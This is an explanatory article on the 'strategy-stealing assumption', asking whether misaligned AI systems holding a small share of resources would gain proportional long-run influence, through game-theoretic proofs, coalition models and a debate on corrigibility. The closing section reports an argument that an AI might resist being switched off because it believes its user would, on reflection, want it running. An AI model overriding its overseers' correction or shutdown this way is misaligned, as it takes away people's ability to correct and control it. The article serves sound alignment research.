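# Whether resources give misaligned AI coalitions proportional influence over the long-run future

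## The claim that influence follows resources

AI safety researchers study what might happen if people built AI systems that pursued goals nobody wanted. One question is how much influence such systems would have over the long-run future if they held a small part of the world's money, computing power and weapons, and people held the rest. The proportionality claim is that a coalition's expected share of that influence equals its share of the world's resources today. Under this claim, the AI systems would neither grow in power until people had no say in anything nor lose all influence to the majority.

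The best-known argument for the claim comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He considered a world in which misaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%, and suggested that humans might hope to see at least 99% of the universe's resources go, in expectation, to things humans like. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and each as good at acquiring influence, the AI is one of 100 equal competitors. Each competitor should expect 1% of the influence, so the human groups together should expect 99%. Christiano took this reasoning from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, which proves it for a class of symmetrical games.

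The claim is about influence in expectation. An expected share of 1% could be certain control of one galaxy in every hundred or a 1% chance of controlling them all, and the argument applies equally to both.

The claim that influence follows resources depends on human groups being as good at acquiring influence as the AI is. Christiano called this premise the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible" influence.

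### The terms

Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its user wants, and misaligned if it is not. In the debate about resources, a misaligned AI pursues goals its human makers or users would not endorse. Christiano's essay uses "unaligned" to mean the same thing. Such an AI need not be hostile to anyone. The standard example is an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips.

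Generic resources are things useful for almost any goal, such as money, computing power, energy, land and weapons. A coalition is a set of agents who act together on an agreed plan, whether or not they want the same things in the end. The 99% in Christiano's case is therefore not one coalition, since people follow many rival plans. His argument requires only 99 human groups that are each as well organised internally as the AI.

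Long-run influence is the degree to which an agent's values determine how the resources of the world, and eventually of the reachable universe, are used. It is flexible if the agent can decide later what to use it for.

The assumption is demanding because it requires influence to be flexible. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the essay in a comment beneath it, pointed out that a misaligned AI serves only its one goal, whereas an aligned AI works for people who do not yet know what they want. The aligned AI might therefore seem to need greater capability just to keep up. An AI that wants paperclips can choose its land and machinery for that purpose from the first day, but people who copied its every step would end up owning paperclip factories. They would need to adapt its plan to keep their options open. In the discussion under his essay, Christiano agreed that the real content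 of the assumption is that a good plan for having a particular long-term effect can be turned into an equally good plan for gaining open-ended influence.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who became the assumption's most persistent critic, described in the same discussion how resources might fail to translate into influence. A misaligned AI might use up things that humans would eventually have valued in order to get things that only it values. If an aligned AI copied this strategy, the loss would be permanent by the time people worked out their goals. Dai then set the case aside because Christiano had described the approach as temporary, ending perhaps within 1,000 years and before anyone had access to most of the universe's resources. The flexibility therefore has to last only until people have decided what they want.

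### Why the assumption might hold

Christiano presents his short positive argument as a set of expectations. He starts by dividing the causes of the long-term outcome into how much influence each set of preferences has and which outcomes are attainable.

Christiano expects groups of agents with different preferences to approach efficient outcomes over time. An outcome is efficient when no available change would make some party better off without making another worse off. If a group's outcome were inefficient, its members could all accept some change, and they should eventually find it. This leaves open which of the many efficient outcomes they reach. Christiano concedes that none of this is obvious, since bargaining sometimes fails. Dai replied that Christiano's argument amounts to saying coordination is easy in the long run, and that he was unsure whether it would be.

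Christiano thinks the range of attainable outcomes depends mostly on facts about distant stars, which nobody on Earth can yet affect. The one exception is that a civilisation that spreads into space sooner will reach more of it. He thinks this effect is tiny, because present decisions shift the date of colonisation by decades, while astronomical events take billions of years. A fifty-year delay is one twenty-millionth of a billion years.

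If both steps are right, people's choices now affect the long run mainly by changing the relative weights of different preferences or by causing extinction. When choices only change the weights, influence looks like a fixed total that the parties divide among themselves, which is the setting where a symmetry argument works. Extinction does not fit that picture, because a party that can cause it can destroy the total instead of competing for a share.

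Christiano observes that one of the main ways preferences get weight today is that the agents who hold them control resources. Strategies for gathering resources look the easiest to copy. An aligned AI can follow a misaligned AI's money-making plan exactly, except that it puts the money in a different bank account. He thinks the same holds for most other ways of gathering resources.

Some strategies work by giving influence to others, such as preferring to do business with people who share one's values. Another person can copy such a strategy only if their own values are at least as common, so a majority can copy it from a minority but not vice versa. This asymmetry favours the humans in the 1% case, which fits Christiano's wording of "at least 99%".

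Some strategies have little to do with resources. His example is a parliament with obscure rules, in which a skilled member can use manoeuvres that advance one set of values but have no counterpart for another. Groups might still be able to copy each other's strategies when choosing institutions, if they keep the option of setting up a different parliament with fairer rules, but he was unsure even of that. He wrote that there "isn't a clean argument" for strategy-stealing, and regarded it as a plausible default from which to look for failures.

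He found eleven ways the assumption could fail, and put first the possibility that people learn to build capable AI without learning to align it. *The strategy-stealing assumption* concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on, provided one then considers the risk from each failure. He added that in practice a large human majority would not be limited to copying a minority's strategy, since it could stop the minority from doing something harmful.

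Readers were less persuaded. On the essay's page at the AI Alignment Forum, 23 people gave a probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. Their answers ranged from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%, and only four were above 50%. The sample is small and self-selected, so it is weak evidence of expert opinion at large. Shah thought that humans who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and were not fighting one another would probably keep at least 99%, but he was puzzled about how the world would get there. He worried about scenarios in which alignment fails and misaligned systems get most of the resources. He allowed that the 99-to-1 split might come about if developers had mostly solved alignment and someone still built a misaligned system by accident or out of malice.

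### Where the name comes from

"Strategy-stealing" is an older term from the mathematics of games, and it misleads people who first meet it in discussions of AI. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) traces it to an argument by John Nash about the board game Hex. Two players take turns colouring hexagons on a symmetrical board. Red tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, Blue tries to connect the left edge to the right, and exactly one of them must succeed. Suppose the second player had a strategy that guaranteed a win. The first player could then colour any hexagon, pretend from that point to be the second player, and follow the same strategy, since the extra hexagon can only help. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. Because the game cannot end in a draw, the first player must have one.

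The "stolen" strategy in this argument is hypothetical. No player takes it from an opponent, and the proof ends by showing that it never existed. The proof also doesn't show the first player how to win, and a winning strategy can exist even if no player can find it in practice. Bodwin and Grossman proved that for a broad class of games that includes Hex, finding a winning first move is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input.

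The same distinction came up when Dai objected that a misaligned AI might follow a long-term plan that the humans' AI could neither observe nor understand. Christiano answered that he imagined the aligned AI using whatever procedure the misaligned AI had used to find its plan, rather than literally observing and copying the plan. Dai proposed "strategy matching" as a better name, but "strategy stealing" remained in use.

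Christiano's answer deals with secrecy but requires more of alignment. In Taylor's setting the majority copies the other side's strategies, so it has to know something about them. She saw a major problem in applying this to the real world, where the right way to gather resources depends on facts such as one's location. It is not obvious how to interpret another agent's policy in a form that someone in a different position could copy. Christiano's argument needs neither copying nor knowledge of the other side's strategies, because he assumes that the humans' AI is just as good at searching for plans. He said explicitly that alignment is meant to make this true. It would have to do so with almost no alignment tax, which is the loss of capability, speed or money that comes with making an AI pursue the intended goals. Dai was not satisfied and gave the example of a person playing chess against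 a superhuman program. The player may see that the program is getting into better positions but be unable to do the same without letting a program of their own choose every move.

### Three claims under one name

People who invoke strategy-stealing may mean any of three claims. The strategy-stealing assumption itself is that human groups have a counterpart available to any strategy a misaligned AI could use. The proportionality claim is that each party ends up with influence in proportion to its resources. The third, which might be called the value claim, is that a proportional share gives a good outcome, so that humans who keep 99% of the influence get something like 99% of what they could have hoped for.

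Soon after the essay appeared, Dai suggested separate terms for two meanings of "strategy-stealing assumption," because he thought people in the debate, himself included, went back and forth between them. Christiano had defined the assumption as concerning only flexible influence, but he had also said he wanted to be able to argue that, under a strategy-stealing assumption, a given AI "would result in an OK outcome." Dai pointed out that this conclusion also requires the universe and human values to be such that capturing flexible influence leads to a good outcome. He had also heard people use the phrase for the research goal of making the assumption true, and Christiano agreed that this goal deserved its own name.

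*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an unsigned essay, imagines a hedge fund with $1 million that mistakenly gives $100,000 to a rival. It splits the remaining money into nine funds of $100,000, each of which copies the rival's methods, so it can expect to keep 90% of the combined wealth. This inference from options to results holds only if the nine funds can work out what the rival is doing and have the staff to do it too. If they fall short, their disadvantage compounds. The essay imagines one party that triples its money every year while another doubles it. At those rates, the faster-growing party could start with 1% of the total and have more than half by the end of the twelfth year.

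Influence can also fail to be proportional to resources even when everyone has the same options. Saving for the distant future is a strategy open to everyone, but people who would rather spend their money now will lose ground to an AI that saves. Conversely, a binding treaty that divided the universe according to present wealth would make shares proportional even if one side had much better strategies.

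The same essay moves from a claim about results to a claim about value in a single sentence, which describes half of the influence as "half as good" as all of it. The claim about value might be right, but it is an assumption about what is worth having, and the symmetry argument doesn't support it.

Whether humans have counterparts to an AI's strategies is partly a matter of argument about which values take a lot of resources to satisfy and which agents can stick to a joint plan. Experiments and incidents with present AI systems are also relevant, because they can show whether AI agents coordinate and what people give up by keeping them under control. Applying this evidence to much more capable systems requires further argument.

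Mathematical proofs support the proportionality claim by showing what a coalition can secure in a game with stated rules, but they cannot show that the world has those rules. Economic models of saving and growth, and models of bargaining under threat, change the rules and estimate how far influence departs from proportionality, though the estimates depend on numbers the modeller picked. Historical cases in which a small party took control of a large one are evidence that strict proportionality has failed among humans. They are weaker evidence about how often it fails, because historians seldom write about the many small parties that failed to gain control.

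The value claim depends on ethics as much as on fact. No experiment will settle whether 99% of the universe is nearly as good as all of it, or whether a misaligned AI could use the other 1% to do something bad enough to outweigh the rest.

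## What the game-theoretic proofs show

Taylor's theorems are about a simplified contest she called a unit-sum game. Each player picks an action from the same list at the same time, and the rules then give each player a share of a single prize. No share is negative, and the shares always add up to one. The result may also depend on a fact about the world that the players don't know, which in Taylor's earlier posts was the colour of the sun. The game is symmetric if a player's share depends only on which actions the players choose, not on who chooses them. If two players in such a game swapped actions, they would swap shares, and everyone else's share would stay the same.

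An action can be a whole plan, including instructions for responding to other players' moves, so a game in which everyone chooses once, at the same time, can represent a contest that lasts for centuries. To apply the game to long-run influence, one can treat each player as an equal parcel of today's resources. A party that owns 30% of the world's resources is then a coalition of 30 players out of 100. The members of a coalition can base their actions on a shared random draw, which lets them all make the same random choice, but each coalition's draw is independent of the others'.

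### A minority has no guarantee

Taylor's first theorem shows that a minority can end up with almost none of the prize. For any number of players and any fraction of the prize less than the whole, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which every majority coalition can expect to get at least that fraction.

Her proof constructs the game, which can be pictured as a row of numbered buttons. Each player presses one, and the players who pressed the most popular button divide the prize equally, with ties going to the lower number. The majority coalition picks a button at random and all its members press it, which makes it the most popular button whatever anyone else does. The other players can only guess which button that is. With 100 players, a coalition of 51 and 1,000 buttons, each outsider has a 1-in-1,000 chance of guessing right, and the 49 outsiders together can expect less than 0.1% of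 the prize. Adding more buttons can bring this share as close to zero as desired.

The 51 don't need to know the outsiders' plans, but they do need to keep secret which button they will press. If the outsiders found out, all 100 players would press the same button and the majority would get 51%. Taylor doubted that a large coalition could keep its dice rolls secret in practice, because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

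Real contests need not resemble the button game, but as a counterexample it rules out any general proof that a coalition with less than half the players can secure a share worth having. A fixed total and symmetrical rules are therefore not enough to establish the proportionality claim, which is that a minority's expected share equals its share of resources.

A similar result holds for a lone player facing everyone else. *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (2024) covers symmetric games in which the payoffs sum to zero, so an equal split gives everyone zero. A single player can secure at most zero against a coalition of all the others. If the coalition's members coordinate their random choices instead of making them separately, the single player can secure only the same amount or less.

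### How a majority secures its share

Christiano's argument draws on the second theorem. Let k be a whole number greater than one. Suppose a coalition contains at least (k−1)/k of the players in a symmetric unit-sum game and knows the policy of the players outside it, meaning the probability that they will make each possible combination of moves. Then the coalition has a policy that gives it an expected share of at least (k−1)/k, whatever the unknown fact about the world turns out to be.

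In the proof, the humans copy the AI's policy. Suppose humans have 90 players and a misaligned AI has ten, so that k is 10. The humans divide into nine groups of ten, and each group independently and randomly chooses a combination of moves according to the AI's policy. The AI and the nine human groups are then the same size and follow the same policy. Because the game is symmetric, they all have the same expected share, so the AI can expect 10% and the humans 90%.

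If the majority doesn't divide evenly into groups, a few players are left over, but the AI is still one of k groups with equal expected shares. Whatever the leftover players do, their shares can't be negative, so the k groups' shares add up to at most the whole prize. The AI's expected share is therefore at most 1/k.

The human groups copy the AI's probabilities, not its actual move. If the AI planned to press a button at random, each human group would pick its own button at random and usually press a different one. Copying also lets the humans benefit from things the AI knows and they don't. If the AI knew which energy technology would work, its policy would be to invest in it, and groups that followed the same policy would invest in it too without knowing why.

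Spying is less of a problem here than in the button game. The humans need shared dice only within groups of ten, which is the same coordination the AI needs for its own ten players. Taylor pointed out that her second theorem therefore doesn't require the majority to be better coordinated than its opponent.

### The colour game

A five-player game that Taylor's readers worked out in response to her post shows that a majority in a symmetric game may be unable to get even a proportional share.

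Each player chooses red or blue. Everyone in the larger group pays 1, and the players in the smaller group divide the money equally. Two of the players form one coalition, the other three form another, and the two agree that one of them will choose red and the other blue. The three can respond in two ways:

- If all three choose the same colour, say blue, there are four players on blue and one on red. The red player collects 4 and their partner pays 1, so the pair gains 3 and the three lose 3.
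- If the three split, say two on blue and one on red, there are three players on blue and two on red. Each red player collects 1.5. The pair gains 0.5, and the three lose 0.5.

The pair therefore wins at least 0.5 in every case. It wins even if the three see its choices before making their own.

These payoffs become shares of a prize if we add 1 to each player's payoff and divide by five. The players who chose the less popular colour then split the whole prize. The three get half of it if they don't all choose the same colour and nothing if they do, so 60% of the players can get no more than 50% of the prize. Taylor's theorem guarantees them exactly this much, because 60% is between one half and two-thirds.

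Versions with more colours do the same for larger populations. If 34 players out of 100 each choose a different one of 34 colours, they can hold the other 66 to half the prize. So nobody can strengthen the theorem without adding assumptions about the game. Its guarantee rises in steps, so a coalition with 51% of the players and one with 66% can each count on 50%. The steps become very small for large majorities, and a coalition with 98.9% of the players can count on just under 98.9%. The steps therefore matter in a contest between near-equals but hardly at all in Christiano's case of a 1% minority.

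The game is fairly contrived. As one reader observed, the three lose because three is odd, not because they are the majority. In a seven-player version, a majority of four can put two members on each colour and get at least two-thirds of the prize. The colour game is good evidence about what can be proved from symmetry alone, but it gives little reason to expect majorities to get less than a proportional share in practice.

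### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee applies to whichever side has the majority, so it protects humans only while they and the AI systems aligned with them are the majority. Taylor called her result good news if a large majority of powerful AI systems turn out to be aligned with human values. If misaligned AI systems held 99% of resources instead, the same theorem would guarantee them 99%, and people would be in the position of the outsiders in the button game.

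The symmetry premise requires a given set of resources to offer the same options to any owner. For example, a million dollars must buy a human group as much influence as it would buy an AI. The premise fails if some goals take fewer resources to pursue than others, or if making an AI safe slows it down. It also fails if a company can legally own land and an AI can't, though that asymmetry favours people.

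The proofs also require the total value of the prize to be fixed. If one side can threaten to destroy part of it, people who want it intact may not be able to make the same threat.

The majority must know the minority's policy, but this requirement is less demanding than it looks if the majority knows all the rules of the game. Two coalitions dividing a fixed total have exactly opposed interests, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies when the number of possible actions is finite. The theorem implies that if the majority can secure some share against every policy that it knows in advance, it also has a single policy that secures that share without knowing which policy it faces. But the majority would have to work this policy out from the rules, including the fact about the world that Taylor left unknown. It might also need a source of randomness shared by all its members, and spies could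 discover the results. Copying the minority requires neither this calculation nor shared randomness, so knowing the minority's policy is very useful to a majority that does not understand its situation well.

Finally, somebody in a different position has to be able to take the same action, which is the difficulty Taylor saw in applying her result to the real world. An AI that owned a chip factory might plan to keep the best chips for itself, but a group that owned farmland couldn't use that plan as written. She suggested treating an action as a way of turning one's circumstances into a strategy for gathering resources. The farmers would then have to work out a more general rule from the AI's plan, perhaps to hold back whatever is scarcest.

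*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* concludes from limits like these that the theorems give little support to Christiano's model. It objects that the first theorem covers only a very specific type of game, and that the second assumes a coalition of a certain size and prior knowledge of the other players' strategies. The first objection is correct but weak, because one specific game is enough to show that minorities have no general guarantee. The size condition isn't a serious problem either, since a human majority of 99% meets it. The objection about prior knowledge is stronger, especially when people understand neither the AI's plan nor the situation it exploits. The assumptions of symmetry and a fixed total are even harder to defend, and the theorem doesn't estimate how much a majority loses when these assumptions hold only roughly.

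### One group on its own

In Christiano's argument, each of the 100 equal competitors expects 1%. Taylor's theorem supports this for the 99 human groups together, provided they all follow the copying policy. A human group acting alone is a minority and can count on its 1% only under much stricter conditions. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for those conditions in symmetric games with more than two players and a fixed total payoff.

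They began with a three-player game that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in the 1940s. Each player chooses 0 or 1. If all three agree, nobody gains or loses. Otherwise the two who agree get 1/2 each and the odd one out loses 1. This is Taylor's button game for three players and two buttons, with the payoffs rescaled so that an equal share counts as zero. If two players have settled on the same number, the third must choose it too to avoid losing. A third player who doesn't know the number has no safe choice, and choosing at random loses half the time.

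Ge and colleagues proved that a player can be sure of an equal share in every such game only if all the opponents use the same strategy and change it slowly enough for the player to learn it. A three-player version of the colour game shows why the opponents' strategies have to match. If one opponent always chooses red and the other always chooses blue, even without conspiring, the third player's colour is always the more popular one and the third player gets nothing.

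When both conditions hold, a player can approach an equal share over many rounds, for example by picking one opponent and copying whatever that opponent did in the previous round. Ge and colleagues showed that the copier's expected payoff per round falls short of an equal share by at most (V+1)/T, where T is the number of rounds and V measures how much the opponents' changes of strategy alter the player's prospects over the whole series. If V is 99 and there are 10,000 rounds, the shortfall is at most 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The copier doesn't have to understand the game. Copying can beat a sophisticated learning method if the opponents' strategies change too fast for the player to work out good replies.

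These results come closer than Taylor's to showing that a party can do well enough by literally copying its rivals, but they apply better to something like online poker than to a struggle over the future. A poker site can match thousands of strangers at random, and Ge and colleagues showed that playing against a random sample from a large pool is almost the same as playing against opponents who all use the pool's average strategy. Misaligned AI systems that sought each other out would not be a random sample. The contest for long-run influence may also have only one round, and then a player who waited to see the result before copying would be too late.

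The same researchers tested programs that learn by playing against copies of themselves, a method used to build strong game-playing AI. In the three-player game, they had each opponent choose one option 51% of the time and the other 49%. In 42% to 52% of runs, the self-play programs settled on the less common option, which loses on average. A program that learned from the opponents' behaviour found the better option every time. All the strategies, including the successful one, did badly against opponents chosen to exploit them.

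Christiano and his critics disagree about whether humans need to know what a misaligned AI is doing. The minimax theorem supports Christiano's view that they do not, if the humans are a united majority that knows the rules. But a single human group needs information about its rivals however well it plans, and even that may not be enough if the rivals work together.

### When allies can turn on each other

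Taylor assumes that a majority stays together. In the colour game, two of the three allies can copy the pair and collect half the prize between them, while the third gets nothing. The two would do better to abandon the third ally than to share with them. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) models what happens when allies are free to do this.

Each party in the model has a certain amount of power, which could be guns, money or skill. Under majority rule, a coalition with more than half of the total power can eliminate everyone else and divide a fixed resource among its members in proportion to their power. The eliminated parties get nothing and can't return. The winners can't make binding promises to each other, so a group with more than half of the coalition's power can then eliminate its former allies.

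Each party foresees whether a coalition will later throw it out, and won't join one that will. A coalition is therefore stable only if no smaller group within it is both stable and strong enough to take over. The least powerful stable coalition with a majority ends up in charge, because each member's share is larger when the coalition's total power is smaller.

Suppose four parties have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The strongest has less than half of the total of 22, so it needs allies. No pair is stable, since the stronger member would eliminate the weaker. The strongest party could propose an alliance of three, but it has more power than any two of the others combined, so it could eliminate both partners afterwards, and they know it. The parties with 3, 4 and 5 can trust one another more, because none of them outweighs the other two and any pair that eliminated the third would then be unstable.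 Together they have 12 out of 22, so they eliminate the strongest party and divide everything.

Changing the numbers slightly can reverse the outcome. Most of the cases below come from Acemoglu and colleagues, and the one with a power of 13 follows from the same rules.

| Powers of the parties | Ruling coalition | Strongest party's share of power | Strongest party's share of the resource |
|---|---|---|---|
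| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4, 5 | 45% | 0% |
| 3, 4, 5, 13 | 13 alone | 52% | 100% |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 4, 7, 10 | 43% | 48% |
| 2, 10, 15, 20, 21 | 2, 20, 21 | 31% | 49% |
| 2, 10, 15, 20, 40 | 10, 15, 20 | 46% | 0% |

The last two cases differ only in the strongest party's power. When that power rises from 21 to 40, the party loses everything, because it becomes too strong for anyone to trust but is still too weak to win alone. Acemoglu and colleagues noted that a party in this position might want to give up some of its weapons.

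If Christiano's 100 competitors had almost equal power, then in the model the 63 weakest would eliminate the 37 strongest and take about 1.6% each. This is because a coalition of nearly equal parties is stable only if its size is one less than a power of two, and 63 is the only such number between 50 and 100. If nobody could tell beforehand who would be slightly stronger, each party's expected share would still be 1%. But an AI known to be slightly behind would expect a larger share than one known to be slightly ahead, which would expect nothing.

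These results are consistent with Taylor's theorem, because the excluded party in each case has less than half the power and the theorem guarantees nothing to such a party. The model adds a reason why a minority might end up with nothing. But it assumes harsher conditions than those in most human societies, where the losing side keeps some property and rights. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research on parliamentary governments, where parties in a coalition tend to get cabinet posts in proportion to their seats and parties left out usually have little say over policy. This fits proportional division among the winners, but the excluded parties can run again at the next election.

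The outcome also changes if some parties can make binding agreements. With three parties, of powers 3, 4 and 5, all three normally share power because no pair is stable. If the two weaker parties could merge permanently, they would have 7 of the 12 units of power and could eliminate the strongest. In this model, a minority that can make binding agreements when others can't may gain far more than its share of power, if it can find partners willing to merge with it.

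## Arguments that some values gain more from the same resources

Taylor's theorem applies only if resources are equally useful to every owner, but their usefulness may depend on what the owner wants. Suppose two groups have equal amounts of money and computing power. One group wants paperclips, and the other wants a humane society, which is much harder to describe to a machine. If AI systems pursue simple goals well and complicated goals badly, the first group will get more influence from the same resources.

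One reviewer found the eleven possible failures in *The strategy-stealing assumption* a "grab-bag of considerations" and wanted to know what they had in common. Lukas Finnveden, another reader of the essay, sorted nine of the eleven into three groups:

- Some goals are easier to pursue than others, so agents who hold them gain more influence from the same resources.
- The contest has no fixed total. One party can threaten to destroy part of the prize, and a small party can leave the work of preventing disasters to larger ones.
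- Humans want other things besides long-run influence, such as staying alive.

Christiano weighed the failures in words and gave no probabilities.

| Possible failure | Finnveden's group | Christiano's view of its weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build capable AI but can't align it | Easier goals | The most important |
| 2. Values drift from one generation to the next | None | The most important in the past, but a small worry now |
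| 3. Institutions pursue goals of their own | Easier goals | A real problem, but less serious than AI alignment |
| 4. Human values depend on fragile humans | Easier goals, other wants | At worst people could survive in storage, which almost certainly won't be necessary |
| 5. Rivals can manipulate the people an AI serves | Easier goals, other wants | Easier to defend against than physical attack, but people may refuse to pay the cost |
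| 6. Some values are easier to argue for | Easier goals, other wants | More important than fragility, because it matters before AI is powerful |
| 7. Bargaining favours some values, for example through threats | No fixed total | Unsure, but possibly a big deal |
| 8. Reckless agents take risks that cautious ones can't | No fixed total | Not a big deal |
| 9. Agents with simple goals unite more easily | Easier goals | Probably not a big problem |
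| 10. Civilisations may have influence through simulations | None | Probably a small part of anyone's influence |
| 11. Humans also care about present spending and about how they get resources | Other wants | Probably not large, though he isn't confident |

These problems need different remedies. Better alignment research could make complicated goals as easy for an AI to pursue as simple ones, whereas threats call for agreements or enforcement. People will have to offset the disadvantage of wanting to stay alive with advantages in other areas.

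Value drift fits none of the groups, but Christiano considers it the most obvious way strategy-stealing has failed historically. However much land he owned, a sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no clear way to act on them, because later generations formed their own values, whereas a noble who thought later generations would be wiser and should get what they wanted only had to wait. Christiano is roughly ten times less worried about this than about other kinds of drift, for two reasons. People today owe their values to earlier generations that gave way, so he is inclined to give way in turn. He also sees a good chance that machines will make most decisions within 60 years, which would make the handover between generations optional. The first reason may make the loss of influence morally acceptable, but the noble with specific wishes still lost it, so the case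 counts against the claim that influence follows resources.

### Goals that are easier to give to a machine

Christiano used paperclips to illustrate what happens if people can't align AI. If every sufficiently capable AI ended up wanting paperclips, building such an AI would work very well for anyone who wanted paperclips and be useless to everyone else. The humans would then be in a weaker position than their 99% of resources suggests, because they couldn't safely use their computers for the work that mattered most.

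In the discussion under the essay, Christiano added that even if researchers knew how to align AI, some people might hand their resources to a misaligned system that "seemed like a good idea at the time." The misaligned share of resources would then grow without any contest.

Institutions could have a similar effect without any AI. If large groups of people are much more effective when they pursue something measurable, such as quarterly profit, then measurable goals will gain influence relative to other goals. An institution that focused only on the next quarter would eventually lose to one that planned ahead, so Christiano expects the long-run winners to pursue some broader version of a short-term measure.

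He thinks institutions are currently too weak for this to be a major danger. A company of 10,000 people may be much smarter than any one of them, but it passes most of its influence to humans as wages and dividends, which they spend as they like. Bureaucracies can seem to serve nobody's wishes, but they are bad at defending themselves and acquiring resources. This argument assumes human staff. A company that replaced its employees with AI would still have shareholders, but it would no longer pass on influence through wages.

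### Whether one AI serves all values equally

An AI can be aligned with its owner and still favour some values over others. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to measure this in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019). He calls a planning method value-neutral if giving it to everyone would leave the balance between their values unchanged.

His measure applies to a planning method and a set of values. The gain for each value is how much better things would go, by that value's standard, if the method pursued it than if the method did nothing. The standard deviation of these gains shows how uneven they are. If three owners with different values gained 10 units each, the standard deviation would be zero and the method would be perfectly neutral. If they gained 18, 10 and 2, the average would still be 10, but the standard deviation would be about 6.5.

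The gains to different values have to be in comparable units, which is hard. One reader pointed out that an AI can do a lot for somebody who wants paperclips and nothing for somebody who wants perpetual motion machines. Any planning method would look biased if the set of values included both.

Hubinger proposed a different measure in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020). It ranks all possible plans by how well they serve a given value, giving simpler plans more weight. It then compares the AI with a quantilizer, a hypothetical decision-maker that picks at random from the top fraction q of the ranking. The AI's optimisation power for that value is −log₂ q bits, where q is the fraction at which the quantilizer does as well as the AI. If q is 1/1,024, the AI has 10 bits of optimisation power, roughly equivalent to drawing 1,024 plans at random and choosing the best.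 An AI is compatible with strategy-stealing if its optimisation power is about the same for all the values that people might want it to serve.

This puts easy and difficult goals on the same scale, because the AI only has to find plans that rank high among those available. The ranking is still meaningless for the person who wants perpetual motion machines, because all plans serve that value equally badly, so Hubinger's definition works only if he excludes such values. Another reader argued that the measure should also correct for the length of the description each value needs, and Hubinger agreed.

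His main example is an AI aligned with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. Pichai wants Google to make money, but presumably he also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in good shape. Suppose the AI tries to do whatever he says but is much better at making money than at improving the world. By the measure, it might have 20 bits of optimisation power for profit, equivalent to picking the best of a million random plans, and 10 bits for the state of the world, equivalent to picking the best of a thousand. Pichai might give the AI a lot of power to make money without realising that his other values would lose out in the long run. Competition from companies with similar systems might also leave him little choice.

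In the Pichai example, humans keep all the influence, but it moves from values that are hard to measure to values that are easy to measure. Hubinger's version of strategy-stealing can therefore fail even if there is only one AI in the world. Christiano's version is about whether humans can match the strategies of other agents. Hubinger acknowledged that he had moved back and forth between the two versions. He expects them to coincide in practice, because developers will probably copy the first successful design, and most early systems will then have the same strengths and weaknesses.

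One reader asked why the owner couldn't tell the AI to hold back on the goals it understood until it had worked out the others. That might work for an owner without rivals, but a company that held back could lose to one that didn't. The reader also doubted that anyone could separate an AI's planning method from its goals cleanly enough to test the method by itself. Hubinger listed experiments as part of the remaining work. His claim that current training methods favour easily measured goals is plausible, but neither post tests it.

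Hubinger also hoped that value-neutrality would help people supervise AI. To keep up with its rivals, an AI may need plans that are hard to justify to a human overseer. If it could show that a plan favoured no particular values, the overseer could approve the plan without following all the reasoning.

### Whether an AI that accepts correction can keep up

Plans that people can't follow were also central to a long exchange about corrigibility between Dai and Christiano in the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction by the people it serves and leave them in control.

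Dai argued that corrigibility makes an AI less competitive because people make mistakes about how to reach their own goals. A corrigible AI that goes along with those mistakes will do worse than a misaligned AI that applies superhuman planning to a fixed goal, and the misaligned AI may also exploit the mistakes. For example, a user might underestimate the future value of a strategic location or of a technology that takes many years to develop. Dai didn't see how an AI could keep up if it relied on such a user to decide what was worth acquiring.

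Christiano replied that the user could give very general instructions, such as asking the AI to acquire flexible influence for later use rather than to start a car company, and let the AI choose which resources to gather. Even an AI that knew nothing about its user could look for a plan that helps with many long-term goals. If the user expected other agents' resources to be more useful, the AI would serve the user better by gathering the same kinds of resources.

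Dai objected that Christiano had previously described much narrower systems. One would learn that its user wanted to schedule an appointment for Tuesday, but would not serve the user's long-term values by pursuing short-term goals very different from the user's own. Christiano had said that a corrigible AI serves "short-term preferences." Dai suspected that Christiano used this phrase narrowly when arguing that the AI would be safe and broadly when arguing that it would be competitive.

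Christiano answered that the narrow systems were only a step in training. The AI that people eventually used would learn from an even smarter AI, which would know everything that misaligned systems knew about which resources were useful. The AI people used would also serve its user's preferences on reflection, or roughly what the user would want after careful thought. He argued that corrigibility makes little sense without serving those preferences. Users may be unable to tell whether they control a complicated situation, so an AI that respects their wish to stay in control can't rely only on their current impression.

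Other readers also had trouble with "short-term." One of them, riceissa, listed six possible meanings, including how far into the future a preference extends and how long the person has thought about it. Christiano said he meant preferences about the near future, but not preferences formed without reflection. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, worried that such an AI would feed people junk food because they like the taste. Christiano replied that people judge the near future partly by what it will lead to, so the AI would take later consequences into account.

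Serving preferences on reflection would make the AI a better planner, but Dai thought it conflicted with the original idea of corrigibility. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, had used the word for an AI that cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. If an AI believes its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running, it might resist when the user tries to switch it off. Christiano agreed that corrigibility and serving preferences on reflection differ. He expected an AI that understood people well to be right on average when it decided not to be corrigible, but he said people might want to enforce corrigibility in every case as a precaution.

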